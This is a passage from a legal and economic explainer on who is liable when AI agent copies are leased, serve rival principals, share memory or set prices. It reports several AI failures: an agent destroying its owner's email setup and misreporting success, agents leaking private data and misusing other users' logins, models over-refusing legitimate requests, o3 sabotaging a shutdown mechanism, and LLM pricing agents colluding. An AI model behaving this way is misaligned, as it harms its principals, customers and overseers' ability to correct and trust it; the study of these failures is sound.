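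An owner who knows about a problem and leaves the copies running could face more serious consequences. According to Vogel, Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed extending the federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage.

Negligence law has another weakness when copies are cheap. Suppose that, even with every reasonable precaution, each copy causes an average of €50 of harm to strangers a year. Twelve copies cause €600 and 1,000 copies cause €50,000, but an owner who took proper care owes nothing in either case. Under strict liability, the owner would pay the €50 for each copy and would have no reason to start a copy that earned less than that. The rule would also make owners pay for accidents they couldn't have prevented, which would be hardest on small businesses like Ana's unless they could get affordable insurance.

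## Who is liable when the agent is leased to someone else?

A lease adds another party who might have to pay for a copy's mistakes. Copy 13 is one of five copies Ana leases to company A. A's travel manager tells it which trips to book, but Ana's instructions, notes and updates still affect how it books them. When something goes wrong, Ana and A can each blame the other.

No court appears to have decided who is liable for a leased AI agent. Lawyers would have to argue from older law, comparing the agent either to a worker whose employer lends him to another firm or to rented equipment.

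### Who controls a leased copy?

| What there is to control | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Which trips to book, and for whom | Company A |
| How to compare prices, and when to ask for approval | Ana, through her standing instructions, and A, through anything it adds |
| Saved notes | Ana at the start, but the copy adds notes from its work for A |
| The model | The provider, though Ana chooses which model to use |
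| Access to airlines and hotels | Ana or A, depending on whose accounts the copy uses |
| Updates and shutdown | Ana |

It is easier to say who controlled a particular mistake than who controls the copy. If copy 13 ignores a traveller's request because of a line in Ana's instructions, A could have prevented the mistake only if the lease let it read and edit that line.

*Acting with AI* (2026) applies a traditional test from employment law. An employer who controls how the work is done is liable for the worker's wrongs, but someone who hires an independent contractor and specifies only the result generally isn't. A user who tells an AI agent to "arrange a speaking slot" has specified only a result, so the paper argues that the developer should be liable if the agent chooses a harmful way to achieve it. By this reasoning, A shouldn't be liable if it only asked for "a room in Lisbon". But the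 argument doesn't settle whether Ana or the provider should pay, because each shaped the copy's methods.

### Three cases about lent workers

In *The Standard Oil Company v. Anderson* (1909), Standard Oil hired a stevedore, a contractor who loads ships, to load cases of oil. The stevedore's men did everything except operate the steam winch that lifted the cases. Standard Oil owned the winch and paid the winchman, and only it could dismiss him. He couldn't see when to lift or lower a load, so one of the stevedore's men signalled to him with a whistle. One day he lowered a load before the signal, and it struck Anderson, a longshoreman working for the stevedore in the ship's hold.

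Standard Oil argued that the winchman was working for the stevedore at that moment. The US Supreme Court asked whose work he was doing, which usually depends on who has the power to direct it. If a firm supplies workers and puts them under the customer's exclusive control, the customer is responsible for their carelessness, but a firm that sells a finished job and keeps control of its workers is responsible for them itself. Standard Oil had sold the stevedore a hoisting service. The Court treated the whistle as information that separate teams need to coordinate on one job, not as an order to the winchman, so Standard Oil had to pay.

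The US Supreme Court also discussed older cases about hired carriages. A passenger who tells the driver where to go isn't responsible for careless driving, unless the passenger specifically directs the careless act.

The British case *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd* (1946) shows how hard it is for an owner to pass responsibility to a hirer. The Board rented a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver negligently injured a man checking cargo. The stevedores decided what the crane should lift, but the Board paid the driver and could dismiss him. According to the summary in Lloyd's Law Reports, the Board's hire terms provided that drivers "shall be the servants of the applicants", meaning the stevedores.

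The House of Lords still held the Board liable. A worker's regular employer has a heavy burden to show that responsibility has moved to the hirer, and can do so only if the hirer had the right to control how the worker did the negligent act. The stevedores had no right to control how the driver handled the crane. The hire contract couldn't change the employer's liability to the injured man, according to Brightmine's summary of the case. If the fault had been in how the stevedores used the crane, they would have counted as the driver's employer for that purpose.

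English courts had long assumed that only one employer could be liable for a worker's mistake. The Court of Appeal abandoned that assumption in Viasystems v Thermal Transfer (2005), which the law firm Pinsent Masons describes in *Viasystems (Tyneside) Limited v (1) Thermal Transfer (Northern) Limited* (2006). A subcontractor, Darwell, was fitting air ducts in a factory with workers from a labour supplier, CAT. CAT's fitter, Megson, sent his assistant, Strang, to fetch some parts. Strang took a short cut back through the ducts and set off the sprinkler system, causing extensive damage. Both Megson and Darwell's supervisor were entitled to tell Strang how to work. The court held both CAT and Darwell liable, and each had to pay half.

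The two judges gave different reasons. Lord Justice May asked who was entitled to give orders about the careless act. Lord Justice Rix asked whether the worker was so much a part of both businesses that both should answer for him. In *The Catholic Child Welfare Society and others v Various Claimants* (2012), the UK Supreme Court preferred Rix's approach and held that a religious institute shared liability for abuse by teachers it had sent to a school, although another body employed them. One reason the court gave for making employers liable is that they usually have more money than the worker and can insure against the risk.

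### Is a leased copy like a lent worker?

The comparison fits the division of control well. If A's manager asks for "Lisbon, Tuesday to Thursday", the request is like a passenger's directions to a driver. If Ana sells finished bookings, her position is much like Standard Oil's. If she lets A rewrite the copy's instructions and approve its purchases, A has far more control than the stevedores had over the crane. Written instructions make it easier to prove who gave which order.

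However, the older cases require the worker to consent to, or at least accept, a change of employer. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a human agent agrees to be under the principal's control, while software does not. A court that insisted on consent could never transfer responsibility for copy 13 from Ana to A. Another court could drop the requirement because a copy has no employment contract to protect, but that would change the rule.

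Vicarious liability still faces the usual obstacle that a program can't legally be negligent. A court might also find that nobody supplied the copy's skill in the way the crane driver supplied his own, because that skill comes partly from Ana's instructions and partly from a model that neither she nor A trained.

### Is it like leased equipment?

Article 2A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of model rules that US states have adopted with variations, governs leases of goods. In New York's version, *Implied Warranty of Merchantability* (2014), a lessor who regularly deals in goods of a certain kind implicitly promises that they are of acceptable quality. The goods must at least match their description well enough to "pass without objection in the trade". The promise doesn't apply to a finance lease, in which the lessor typically only funds equipment the customer chose from a supplier. Another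 warranty can apply if the lessor knows the customer's particular purpose and the customer relies on the lessor's judgement.

These warranties would help A because A wouldn't have to prove that Ana was careless. If Ana advertised copy 13 as able to book refundable rooms on request and it couldn't, she would have broken her promise even if she had tested it thoroughly.

But Article 2A covers goods, not services, and courts have struggled to separate the two, according to a Minnesota House of Representatives summary of recent amendments. Those amendments introduced the "hybrid lease", which combines goods with services or a software licence. Under New York's *Scope* (2025), in force since June 2026, if the goods are the less important part of the lease, only the Article 2A rules that mainly concern the goods apply. If Ana leases A a tablet with copy 13 on it, Article 2A would probably cover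 a faulty screen but not a bad booking by the copy. If A reaches the copy over the internet, there may be no goods for Article 2A to cover.

A different rule, negligent entrustment, can make a lessor liable for giving equipment to someone the lessor knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. If Ana knew that company A had already used rented agents to place fraudulent orders, leasing it five more would be an obvious risk. But the traditional rule covers physical harm, so it would be hard to apply to a booking that only costs someone money.

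The hirer can also be careless in choosing an agent. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply the law on negligent hiring and supervision to AI agents. Under that approach, A could be liable if it hired copy 13 without checking that the copy was suitable, or ignored signs that the copy was making mistakes. They acknowledge that their analysis relies partly on hypothetical cases.

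The Graves Amendment, a US federal law from 2005, protects car rental companies from state laws that make a car's owner liable for the driver's accidents. Under the US Code's *Rented or leased motor vehicle safety and responsibility*, a company that rents out vehicles isn't liable merely because it owns them, provided that it wasn't negligent and committed no crime. States can still require rental companies to carry insurance. The law firm Lewis Brisbois notes that the law usually protects lessors because they seldom do anything negligent themselves.

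The amendment covers only motor vehicles, so it doesn't protect Ana. She may not need such protection unless a state makes owners of AI agents automatically liable. Even then, a similar protection might not help her much. A rental company's customer controls the car, but Ana's instructions continue to influence copy 13 throughout the lease, so a victim would have more opportunities to argue that she was negligent.

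### One bad booking, three possible causes

Suppose A uses copy 13 to book a room for Carla, a freelance trainer who will pay for it herself. Carla asks for free cancellation, but the copy books a non-refundable room for €900. She falls ill, cancels and loses the money. There are three possible explanations:

- **A's instruction:** A's manager knew about Carla's request but told the copy to take the cheapest rate anyway.
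- **Ana's setup:** A passed on the request correctly, but Ana had left in an old instruction to choose the cheapest room whenever prices differed by more than 20%.
- **The model:** A and Ana both gave clear and correct instructions, and the copy ignored them.

Courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in tort, so Carla might do better to claim under her contract with A. The table assumes that a court allows a tort claim and treats the copy like a worker or equipment.

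| Approach | A's instruction | Ana's setup | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lent worker, one employer liable | A pays, because it directed the mistake | Ana pays, because she kept control of that instruction | Ana probably pays, as the regular employer |
| Lent worker, both liable | Carla may be able to claim from either, but A should bear most of the loss | Carla may be able to claim from either, but Ana should bear most of the loss | Carla may be able to claim from either, and they might split the loss |
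| Leased equipment | A pays, because it misused a working agent | Ana pays if leaving the instruction in was careless | Carla has no claim against Ana or A if both took reasonable care |

When either A or Ana is clearly at fault, that party is liable under most of the comparisons. An English judge assigned liability in the same way in *Donovan v Laing, Wharton and Down Construction Syndicate Ltd* (1893), suggesting that a crane's owner might be liable if its driver had let the crane fall into disrepair, but not for an accident caused by how the hirer had it operated.

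The comparison matters most when the model fails. If copy 13 is like a lent worker, Ana may owe Carla €900 even if she did nothing wrong. If it is like a rented machine, Carla may have to bear the loss or try to recover it from the provider. A could still have a claim against Ana for any loss of its own if Article 2A's warranties applied.

Sometimes the two instructions would cause a mistake only in combination. A might tell the copy to "keep hotel costs down", which it would normally apply only to rooms that meet the traveller's requirements. Combined with Ana's old instruction, this might make it ignore free cancellation. If repeated test bookings went wrong only when both instructions were present, sharing liability, as in Viasystems, would be fairer than making either party pay everything.

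### Indemnities and insurance

The lease can't take away Carla's claim, but it can determine whether Ana or A ends up paying. Crane owners have long used indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's loss. In *Wright v. Tyne Improvement Commissioners and Another* (1968), the hirers had agreed to cover loss arising "directly or indirectly" from a crane's use. A docker was in a wagon, about to unload timber hanging from the crane, when someone else negligently moved the wagon. The owners were liable to him, and they and the hirers then disputed whether the indemnity covered an accident in which the crane itself was not at fault.

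Businesses that offer AI agents use similar clauses. utxo AG, a Swiss company that sells agent services to businesses, requires customers to cover claims arising from their inputs or their use of the agent's output. If Ana used that clause, she might be able to pay Carla €900 and then demand it from A, even if her own setup caused the mistake. A would argue that the clause wasn't meant to cover Ana's errors.

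utxo AG also limits its liability to the customer's annual fees. In a lease, a cap like that would protect Ana, and A would have to bear any larger loss itself.

Marketplaces usually try to stay out of these disputes. IBM's *watsonx Orchestrate Catalog Listing Agreement* requires vendors to cover IBM's costs if their dispute with a customer leads to a claim against IBM. AgenticAiHome's *Terms of Service* (2026) disclaim responsibility for any damage from an agent's work. No court appears to have ruled on how such terms apply to an AI agent's mistake.

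A fairer lease would make A cover losses caused by its orders and Ana cover losses caused by her instructions and updates. It would also need a rule for unexplained mistakes, such as an equal split. Either side might be unable to pay, so the lease should require both to carry insurance that covers mistakes by AI agents. They should check the terms with their insurers, because a policy may cover carelessness but not liability that a business accepts by contract.

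### Permitted uses, copying and subletting

A lease should specify what the hirer may use the copy for. VaultAI's *On-Chain Agent Ownership* describes leases that restrict an agent to certain tasks or industries. utxo AG tells customers not to rely on its agents for medical diagnosis or legal advice, among other uses. Ana could ban bookings for people who need medical assistance. But if she later noticed such bookings and did nothing, a court might give the ban little weight.

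The hirer might also make further copies of the agent or lease it to someone else. Ana could then run risks for a company she has never heard of, without a fee. Blycha and colleagues warn that agents themselves can create lasting copies, with no record of the legal authority each copy acts under.

Commercial terms often prohibit customers from leasing an agent to someone else. SalesApe's *Software as a Service (SaaS) and Related Services Agreement* bars customers from renting, leasing or sublicensing its product. utxo AG bans copying without its permission. It lets a customer's business partners use an agent in some cases, but the customer remains liable for what those partners do.

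A ban gives Ana a claim against A if A breaks it, but it doesn't prevent copying. She would be better protected if the leased copies ran on her own servers, with tokens that don't allow further delegation. Ethereum's *ERC-7857*, a technical proposal for trading agents, distinguishes between cloning an agent and authorising someone to use it. Cloning gives the recipient the agent's data. An authorised user can send the agent requests but can't read its data, and the owner can withdraw the authorisation. Authorised use depends on a secure system to run the agent, which the proposal leaves others to design.

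### Updates during the lease

If Ana improves an instruction for her own customers, the change may also affect the copies at A. She would normally be responsible for a fault in the update. If she sends A a correction and A refuses to install it, A should bear more of the responsibility. The lease should require Ana to give notice of important changes and let A test them first, except when she has to fix a dangerous fault immediately. utxo AG promises no updates unless the parties agree otherwise, but may make improvements at its discretion.

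A copy can also change without an update, because it learns from its work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a producer can be strictly liable for a defect that arises from what a system learns after deployment. That might help someone injured by a leased copy, but it wouldn't help Carla, whose loss is purely financial.

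Ana may need to stop a leased copy before the lease ends. Article 2A protects a lessee's undisturbed use of leased goods against claims that arise from the lessor's own acts, according to an official comment reproduced by the Alaska Legislature. A could argue by analogy that a sudden shutdown breaks Ana's promise to let it use the copy. The lease should therefore allow an emergency stop and specify whether A gets a refund.

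IBM gives existing customers more continuity. It can suspend an agent's listing if it has reasonable concerns that the agent causes harm, but existing customers can keep using the agent. A vendor that withdraws an agent must support existing customers for up to 12 months. This protects a customer whose business depends on the agent, but it would work badly if a copy kept making expensive mistakes.

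### Returning a copy

When A returns its copy of the agent, the copy may contain A's travel plans, staff preferences and passport details. If Ana leases it to another company without deleting this information, she could reveal A's secrets. If A keeps a backup, the backup may still contain Ana's instructions and customer notes.

The lease should give each of them specific tasks at the end:

- Ana and A revoke any credentials they gave the copy, and check for orders that other companies haven't processed yet.
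- A deletes its backups and any further copies it made.
- Ana deletes A's private notes from the copy, or shuts it down and starts a new one for the next hirer.
- A keeps the bookings and reports it paid for, and both keep the records they may need in a dispute.

Some of these tasks are hard to verify. A can send Ana a statement that it has deleted every backup, but she usually can't search its computers. Running the copy on her own servers would avoid that problem, but A would then have to trust her to delete its data.

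Deletion can also destroy evidence that Ana and A would need if Carla complained after the lease ended. They could encrypt the relevant records and store them with an independent company that agrees to release them only for a dispute and to delete them after the deadline for legal claims.

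## Can one agent serve several principals loyally and keep their secrets?

A good lease settles who pays for a copy's mistakes, but the hirers' interests can conflict even when no copy makes a mistake. Suppose a Lisbon hotel has five rooms left at €180 each, and companies A and B each need all five. A would pay up to €260 per room, and B up to €220. The copies they lease from Ana send orders that include these limits to the same booking subagent, S, so S knows both.

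S can't get the rooms for both companies, and it can harm either one by sharing what it knows. If S tells A what B's limit is, A can offer €221 and outbid B. If S tells the hotel A's limit, the hotel can raise its price to €260, which would cost A an extra €400.

### The rules for human agents

A human booking agent can work for several clients at once, as section 3.14 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency recognises. Section 8.03 bars an agent from dealing with a principal on behalf of an adverse party. That rule would clearly apply if B already had the rooms and S arranged for A to buy them from B. It fits two rival buyers less well, but the agent still owes each a general duty of loyalty. Cheong and colleagues summarise the rules as requiring every principal's informed consent.

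Under section 8.05, an agent may not use or pass on a principal's confidential information for anyone else's benefit. A human in S's position wouldn't be allowed to use B's €220 limit to choose A's offer, even if they never told A the figure.

Consent can excuse a conflict under section 8.06, but the agent must first disclose whatever would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. For A, the most useful fact is B's limit, which the agent has to keep secret. The agent could tell A only that another client wants the same rooms, but if A knows that B is the only other client, even that reveals B's plans. An agent who can't disclose enough to get proper consent may have to step aside.

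Section 5.03 generally treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows, if the fact matters to the agent's work for that principal. Suppose S, while working for B, reads a public notice about building work at the hotel in May, and then books May rooms for A. If A complains that nobody warned it about the noise, the hotel can argue that A's agent knew. The rule excludes facts the agent must keep secret for someone else, so A wouldn't count as knowing B's limit.

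### Two clients paying one agent

S has no use for money, but the firm that operates it does, and that firm writes its instructions. In *Common Agency* (1986), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed what happens when several principals separately reward one agent.

Suppose S searches for better hotel rates, and each hour of searching saves A €60 and B €60. The companies can't see how long S searches, so they pay the operator only a commission on their savings. Let *a* and *b* be the commissions that A and B pay for each €60 saved. The cost of running S starts near zero and rises by €10 an hour with each hour already spent. The operator stops when further searching would cost more than it earns, so the number of hours is

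*h* = (*a* + *b*) / 10,

and A's gain is (60 − *a*) × *h*.

| How the companies set commissions | A pays | B pays | Hours | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | €30 | €30 | 6 | €180 | €180 |
| Separately | €20 | €20 | 4 | €160 | €160 |
| A keeps to €30, B does what suits it best | €30 | €15 | 4.5 | €135 | €202.50 |

When the companies act separately, each ignores what the search saves the other, so both pay too little. Both would gain by agreeing on €30, but B could then gain even more by cutting its commission and relying on A's.

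Even acting together, the principals would get less than the 12 hours of searching that would be best overall, because to encourage the last hour they have to pay commission on every hour. Bernheim and Whinston proved that principals acting separately get the efficient result only if, acting together, they could get it without paying extra for effort they can't see.

The companies' interests conflict directly over the last five rooms. At the list price, going first would gain B €40 a room and A €80. If the operator sold priority, A could outbid B by paying slightly more than €40 a room, or about €200 in total. The operator would then profit from the conflict and have less reason to look for five more rooms elsewhere.

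### Experiments with several users

Even when nobody is paying for influence, language models have trouble serving several people. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models with simulated users in three situations. In the first, users with different levels of authority gave the model instructions that sometimes conflicted. In the second, the model had to guard confidential information that only some users were allowed to see. In the third, it had to find a meeting time that suited everyone.

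Most models were less accurate when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94.2% of the required instructions correctly when requests were compatible, but 86.8% when they conflicted. Models also protected secrets less well as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but correctly served only 60.4% of the people entitled to the information. The best model at scheduling failed in about a fifth of cases.

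Much of the difficulty seems to come from keeping track of several people. In a further test of four older models, Yang and colleagues kept the constraints the same but had one organizer speak for all the participants in a meeting. The models' success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points.

An agent may also have to protect its principal from the person it is talking to. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, gave 13 models a principal's private facts and limits, then had another party press them for information or concessions. Some failures were subtle. An agent could weaken a seller's position by mentioning that she was eager to sell, even without revealing her lowest price. Similarly, S could harm A by telling the hotel that A needed the rooms urgently.

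Nine models failed in at most about 20% of trials. Three others failed in more than half, mostly because they refused their own principal's legitimate requests. On new test cases, the more selective models leaked information in 18% of trials and wrongly refused in 9%, while the over-refusing models leaked in 1% and wrongly refused in 82%. Better instructions and extra training changed the balance between the two errors but did not remove the trade-off. One of the two researchers works at Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate by phone and so has an interest in the problem.

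### The agent that disabled its own email

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents with email accounts, chat access and control of their own virtual machines. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

A researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed but later revealed that the secret existed, and the researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher approved a more drastic solution, Ash wiped its local email setup and reported success. Ash's owner had to reinstall the software, and found the original email still on the provider's website.

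Ash therefore damaged its owner's property for someone else's benefit but did not protect the secret. The next day, it posted an account of the incident on Moltbook.

Agents in the study also gave away private information. One agent, Jarvis, refused to provide a Social Security number from an email, but disclosed it along with bank and medical details when the same person asked for the whole email. Another, Ash, handed over a list of senders and subjects, then the text of nine messages, in the case of the 124 emails that Cheong and colleagues cite. The researchers were looking for failures, so the study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often.

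### Secrets in shared memory

S may keep A's and B's hotel logins in the same memory, and could then use the wrong one. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studied this risk in a simulated environment with 99 users and a shared store of 763 past logins. When an agent looked up notes for a task, it received another user's login for 84.7% of the apps it needed. In trials with ordinary notes, however, agents used the wrong login in at most 3 of 60 runs.

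The danger was much greater when the right login was missing. When So and colleagues replaced it with another user's login, listed without a name in the current user's records, seven models used the wrong login in 80% to 94% of runs, and some changed the other person's account. Task scores can hide this problem. In one run, an agent bought the right earbuds with another user's saved card and passed every test.

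Adding the owner's name to each note reduced misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1, but much of the misuse returned when the notes named the wrong owner. Names therefore help but don't reliably prevent misuse. Only dividing the store by user kept other people's logins out of the agent's notes altogether. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which dividing the store worked, as did checking who owned each entry before the agent saw it.

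Secrets can also leak between parts of one person's life. *PersistBench* (2026) found that models were especially likely to bring stored medical information into professional tasks where it didn't belong. If Ana used one copy for both her medical appointments and her business, keeping other users out of its memory wouldn't stop it from bringing her medical information into her business tasks.

### Comparing the safeguards

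| Safeguard | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copies of S with separate memory | A's copy of S doesn't know B's limit | The copies share training and an owner, and may share lessons |
| A fixed order of priority | Everyone knows whose order comes first | S still knows both limits |
| Disclosure and consent | A and B can choose another agent | Disclosure may reveal a rival's plans |
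| Refusal to act | S favours neither company | Both may lose the rooms |

Separate copies protect secrets best, provided that neither copy can actually reach the other's memory. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system in which an agent could read another group's records despite a rule against it, because the software checked which customer the agent belonged to but not which group. The developers fixed this on 31 May 2026.

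An agent that has everyone's secrets can still leak them when it talks to one person at a time. Yang and colleagues removed the other users from conversations about confidential information but left that information available to the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then protected it better, but three other models leaked more. GPT-5.2 leaked in none of the group conversations and in 32% of those where it was alone with the attacker.

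*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) gave each user a separate worker and used a program to check every reply. The researchers measured no leaks in any of the four models they tested, compared with leaks in up to 6.8% of cases without the program. But the program searched for the same listed words that the researchers used to measure leaks, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed. The program might block "€260" but miss "they can go well above €250".

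The simplest protection is to withhold the secret from S. A spending limit in a token stops S from overspending, but it may also reveal to S, or to a hotel that can read the token, how much the company would pay. A's copy could instead ask S for the current price, compare it with A's private limit, and authorise a purchase at exactly that price.

A fixed order of priority works better in an ordinary program than in a model's instructions. Yang and colleagues gave four models a list of users' authority levels and a procedure for resolving conflicts. One model became 7.3 percentage points more accurate, another 5.8 points less accurate, and the other two showed no clear change. A and B are also equal customers, so neither has authority over the other. S's operator could use a first-come, first-served queue and tell both companies beforehand.

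Consent is easier to get before a conflict arises. When A and B sign up, the operator can tell them that S serves competing customers and ask them to accept the queue. They should also have a say in whether S learns from their bookings. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a way for agents to share experience across users and calls for appropriate consent and safeguards in real use.

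Refusal is best as a last resort. If S rejects both orders, somebody else may take the rooms. S could instead reject only the later order and tell that company to book elsewhere, without naming the other client or revealing what it would have paid. Some refusals are necessary whatever the client wants. Cheong and colleagues warn that complete loyalty to one user could be dangerous if it meant ignoring the provider's safety rules.

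### What separate copies still share

The copies still have the same training, so they may make the same mistakes and negotiate in the same way. A hotel that learns how far A's copy usually raises its first offer could use that knowledge against B's copy.

The copies at A and B also have the same owner, Ana. If she can read their memories, she can combine the secrets they keep apart. She can also send both copies an instruction that favours one company. The lease can forbid both acts, but the companies would need access controls or an independent audit to know whether she complied.

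Finally, Ana may want to collect what the copies learn. Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, tested a system that sorts lessons by who may see them: everyone, one user, one agent, or one user working with one agent. The part that reads a user's private material can write only to that user's memory.

Sharing lessons raised agents' task completion rate by up to 16 percentage points, compared with 4 points when each user-agent pair kept a separate memory, so complete separation gives up some of this improvement. At most 0.02% of the privacy checks found a planted private fact where it shouldn't have been, but about 1% to 5% found users' preferences in other users' memories.

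For a business, a preference can be a secret. "This airline's website often fails on Sunday nights" is safe to share, but "book near the Porto factory early" may reveal A's plans. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a research group's shared agent records one scientist's preferred methods and so reveals unpublished work to a colleague. The private facts that Wang and colleagues planted included personal details, which are easier to recognise than a commercial plan implied by a useful tip.

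### Rivals that lease the same pricing agent

Separate memories may not be enough when the hirers compete on price. Suppose two Lisbon hotels lease copies of one pricing agent, and the copies never communicate. If both hotels charge €150 a room, each earns €5,000 a night. If both charge €180, each earns €7,000. If one cuts its price to €150 while the other stays at €180, the first earns €8,000 that night and the other earns €3,000.

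A copy may calculate that an extra €1,000 tonight isn't worth a price war that would cost its hotel €2,000 on every later night. The other copy has the same model and instructions, so it is likely to reach the same conclusion. Guests then pay €30 more even though the hotels never agreed on a price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pricing agents built on a language model set prices above the competitive level in simulated markets without being told to collude.

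Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price fixing, applies only if businesses have made an agreement, so they can usually respond independently to a rival's public prices. It is harder to tell whether businesses have made an agreement when they knowingly give the same agent control over their prices.

In the best-known dispute, the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 over its software, which recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data on rents and occupancy, and that the software used this data in its recommendations to all of them. RealPage denied wrongdoing.

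In November 2025, the department announced a settlement, subject to court approval. RealPage's software would stop using competitors' private data to set rents, and the company could train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old. The company would also have to change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. Landlords had separately agreed to pay more than $140 million to settle tenants' claims.

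In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), by contrast, guests complained that several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip used the same pricing software, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claim. It held that the hotels' separate licences for the software did not by themselves restrain competition. The claim before the court did not depend on the software sharing one hotel's confidential data with another.

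An owner who collects private prices from one hotel's copy and uses them to improve a rival's copy therefore takes a greater risk than one who keeps the data separate. But even with separate data, two copies can still choose the same high price because they reason alike. An owner could reduce that risk by leasing pricing copies to only one hotel in each local market.

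## Should copies be registered, or placed inside a legal entity?

Before a court can apply any rule about AI agents, it has to know which agent acted and for whom. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets an assistant, Claude 6.1-Agent, speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult a service built on another company's model and work with a group of small, cheap agents that examine nearby routers. Twenty minutes later, the home's smart speaker reports that the connection can be 60% better.

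Three months later, two FBI agents are at the door. The home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's, because some AI agent got in with default passwords. The small AI agents no longer exist. Something that called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes, but nobody admits to running it.

The FBI needs to find a person to hold responsible. If a court also wanted to penalise the agent itself, it would have to decide whether the original Claude and its seventeen copies were one agent or eighteen.

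### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties each action of an AI agent to a human, much as banks must know who is behind an account. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty on a unit changes its behavior.

An earlier proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) by Alan Chan and colleagues, would give an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the instance could look up, for example, its safety certificates or whom to contact if it malfunctions. Ana's copies 7 and 13 would have different identifiers, and both could lead to her. These identifiers would provide thin identity, but they wouldn't reveal whether the two copies had the same goals.

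Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity isn't enough, because the human may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Even a careful owner can't predict or watch everything an agent does. They compare this with an employee who commits murder at work. If the law could punish only the employer, it would give the employee, who is best able to prevent the crime, no reason to do so.

They use identical twins to explain why goals matter. If one twin always takes the blame for the other and the guilty twin doesn't care, punishment deters nobody. If the twins are happy as long as either of them succeeds, punishing one leaves the other free to finish the job. Likewise, if copies 7 and 8 both aim to fill Ana's order book, shutting down copy 7 hardly hinders that aim, because copy 8 can take over. But if copy 7 aims to make the bookings itself, shutting it down prevents it from achieving that aim.

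A little evidence suggests that a model's behaviour can depend on whether other copies exist. In initial tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when their instructions said that the computer held "the only copy of you". Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the new wording was also more dramatic than the original instruction, which alone may have changed the models' behaviour.

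### A company that AI agents run

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" (A-corp), which humans own and AI agents run. It can hold property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued. Ana could use one for her 12 copies as follows.

1. She registers the company, discloses that she owns it and puts in €5,000.
2. She gives one copy, the manager, the digital key that controls the company.
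3. The manager issues limited tokens to the other copies. Copy 3 may only search for rooms, while copy 7 may spend up to €800 on a booking.
4. Copy 7 books a room and presents its token. The hotel checks the token against a public register and makes the contract with the company.
5. If the booking causes harm, the victim can sue the company, which may lose its €5,000.

A copy's act legally counts as the company's only if the copy has a valid certificate. If it does, the company can't escape responsibility by arguing that the copy disobeyed its manager. The hotel also doesn't need to know whether today's copy 7 is "the same" agent as yesterday's.

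Owners would normally risk only what they had put in. If Ben, the customer with the nut allergy, won €9,000 from the company, the company could pay only €5,000. Ana would owe the rest only under existing exceptions, for example if she had been careless herself, had mixed the company's money with her own or had given it far too little money. Arbel and colleagues favour this limit partly because it would encourage owners to use A-corps, but they would accept wider liability if it proved necessary in practice.

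A compulsory bond would protect Ben better. Blycha and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for three levels of registration. The lowest gives an agent an identifier, the middle one records its function and the person responsible for it, and the highest also requires a bond that can pay for harm.

### From scarce resources to coherent goals

An A-corp provides thin identity simply because the register names its owner. The case for thick identity is a prediction about how AI agents will behave:

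- An agent needs resources, above all computing power, to achieve any goal.
- The A-corp holds those resources, and whoever has the key controls them.
- The manager will therefore give broad powers only to agents that share its goals, and narrow powers to the rest.
- A-corps whose managers choose badly will waste their money and close. The survivors will behave as if they had one coherent set of goals, and the threat of losing money will influence them.

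In one of the article's examples, the copy that controls the company wants to book a flight to Istanbul, and another copy wants to book one to Copenhagen instead. The controlling copy might let the other look up cars to the airport but not buy a ticket.

The first step is hard to dispute, since an agent can't run without computing power. But an agent can need money today without a stake in the company's balance next month. If copy 7's only goal is to book Ben's room, it achieves that goal in ten minutes, and a fine six months later doesn't undo the booking. The argument works better for a manager with a long-term goal than for the short-lived copies that do most of the work.

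Even a manager may have little reason to save, because the money belongs to the owner. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner whose goals differ from the AI's might take out all the assets and close the company. They suggest that an owner could instead let successful AI managers spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary, though an owner like Ana may not want to pay her booking software.

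The threat of a penalty is also limited by what the company owns. Suppose a harmful shortcut is worth *G* to the company. Let *p* be the chance that a court makes it pay, *H* the amount it would owe and *K* its total assets. The threat outweighs the gain only if

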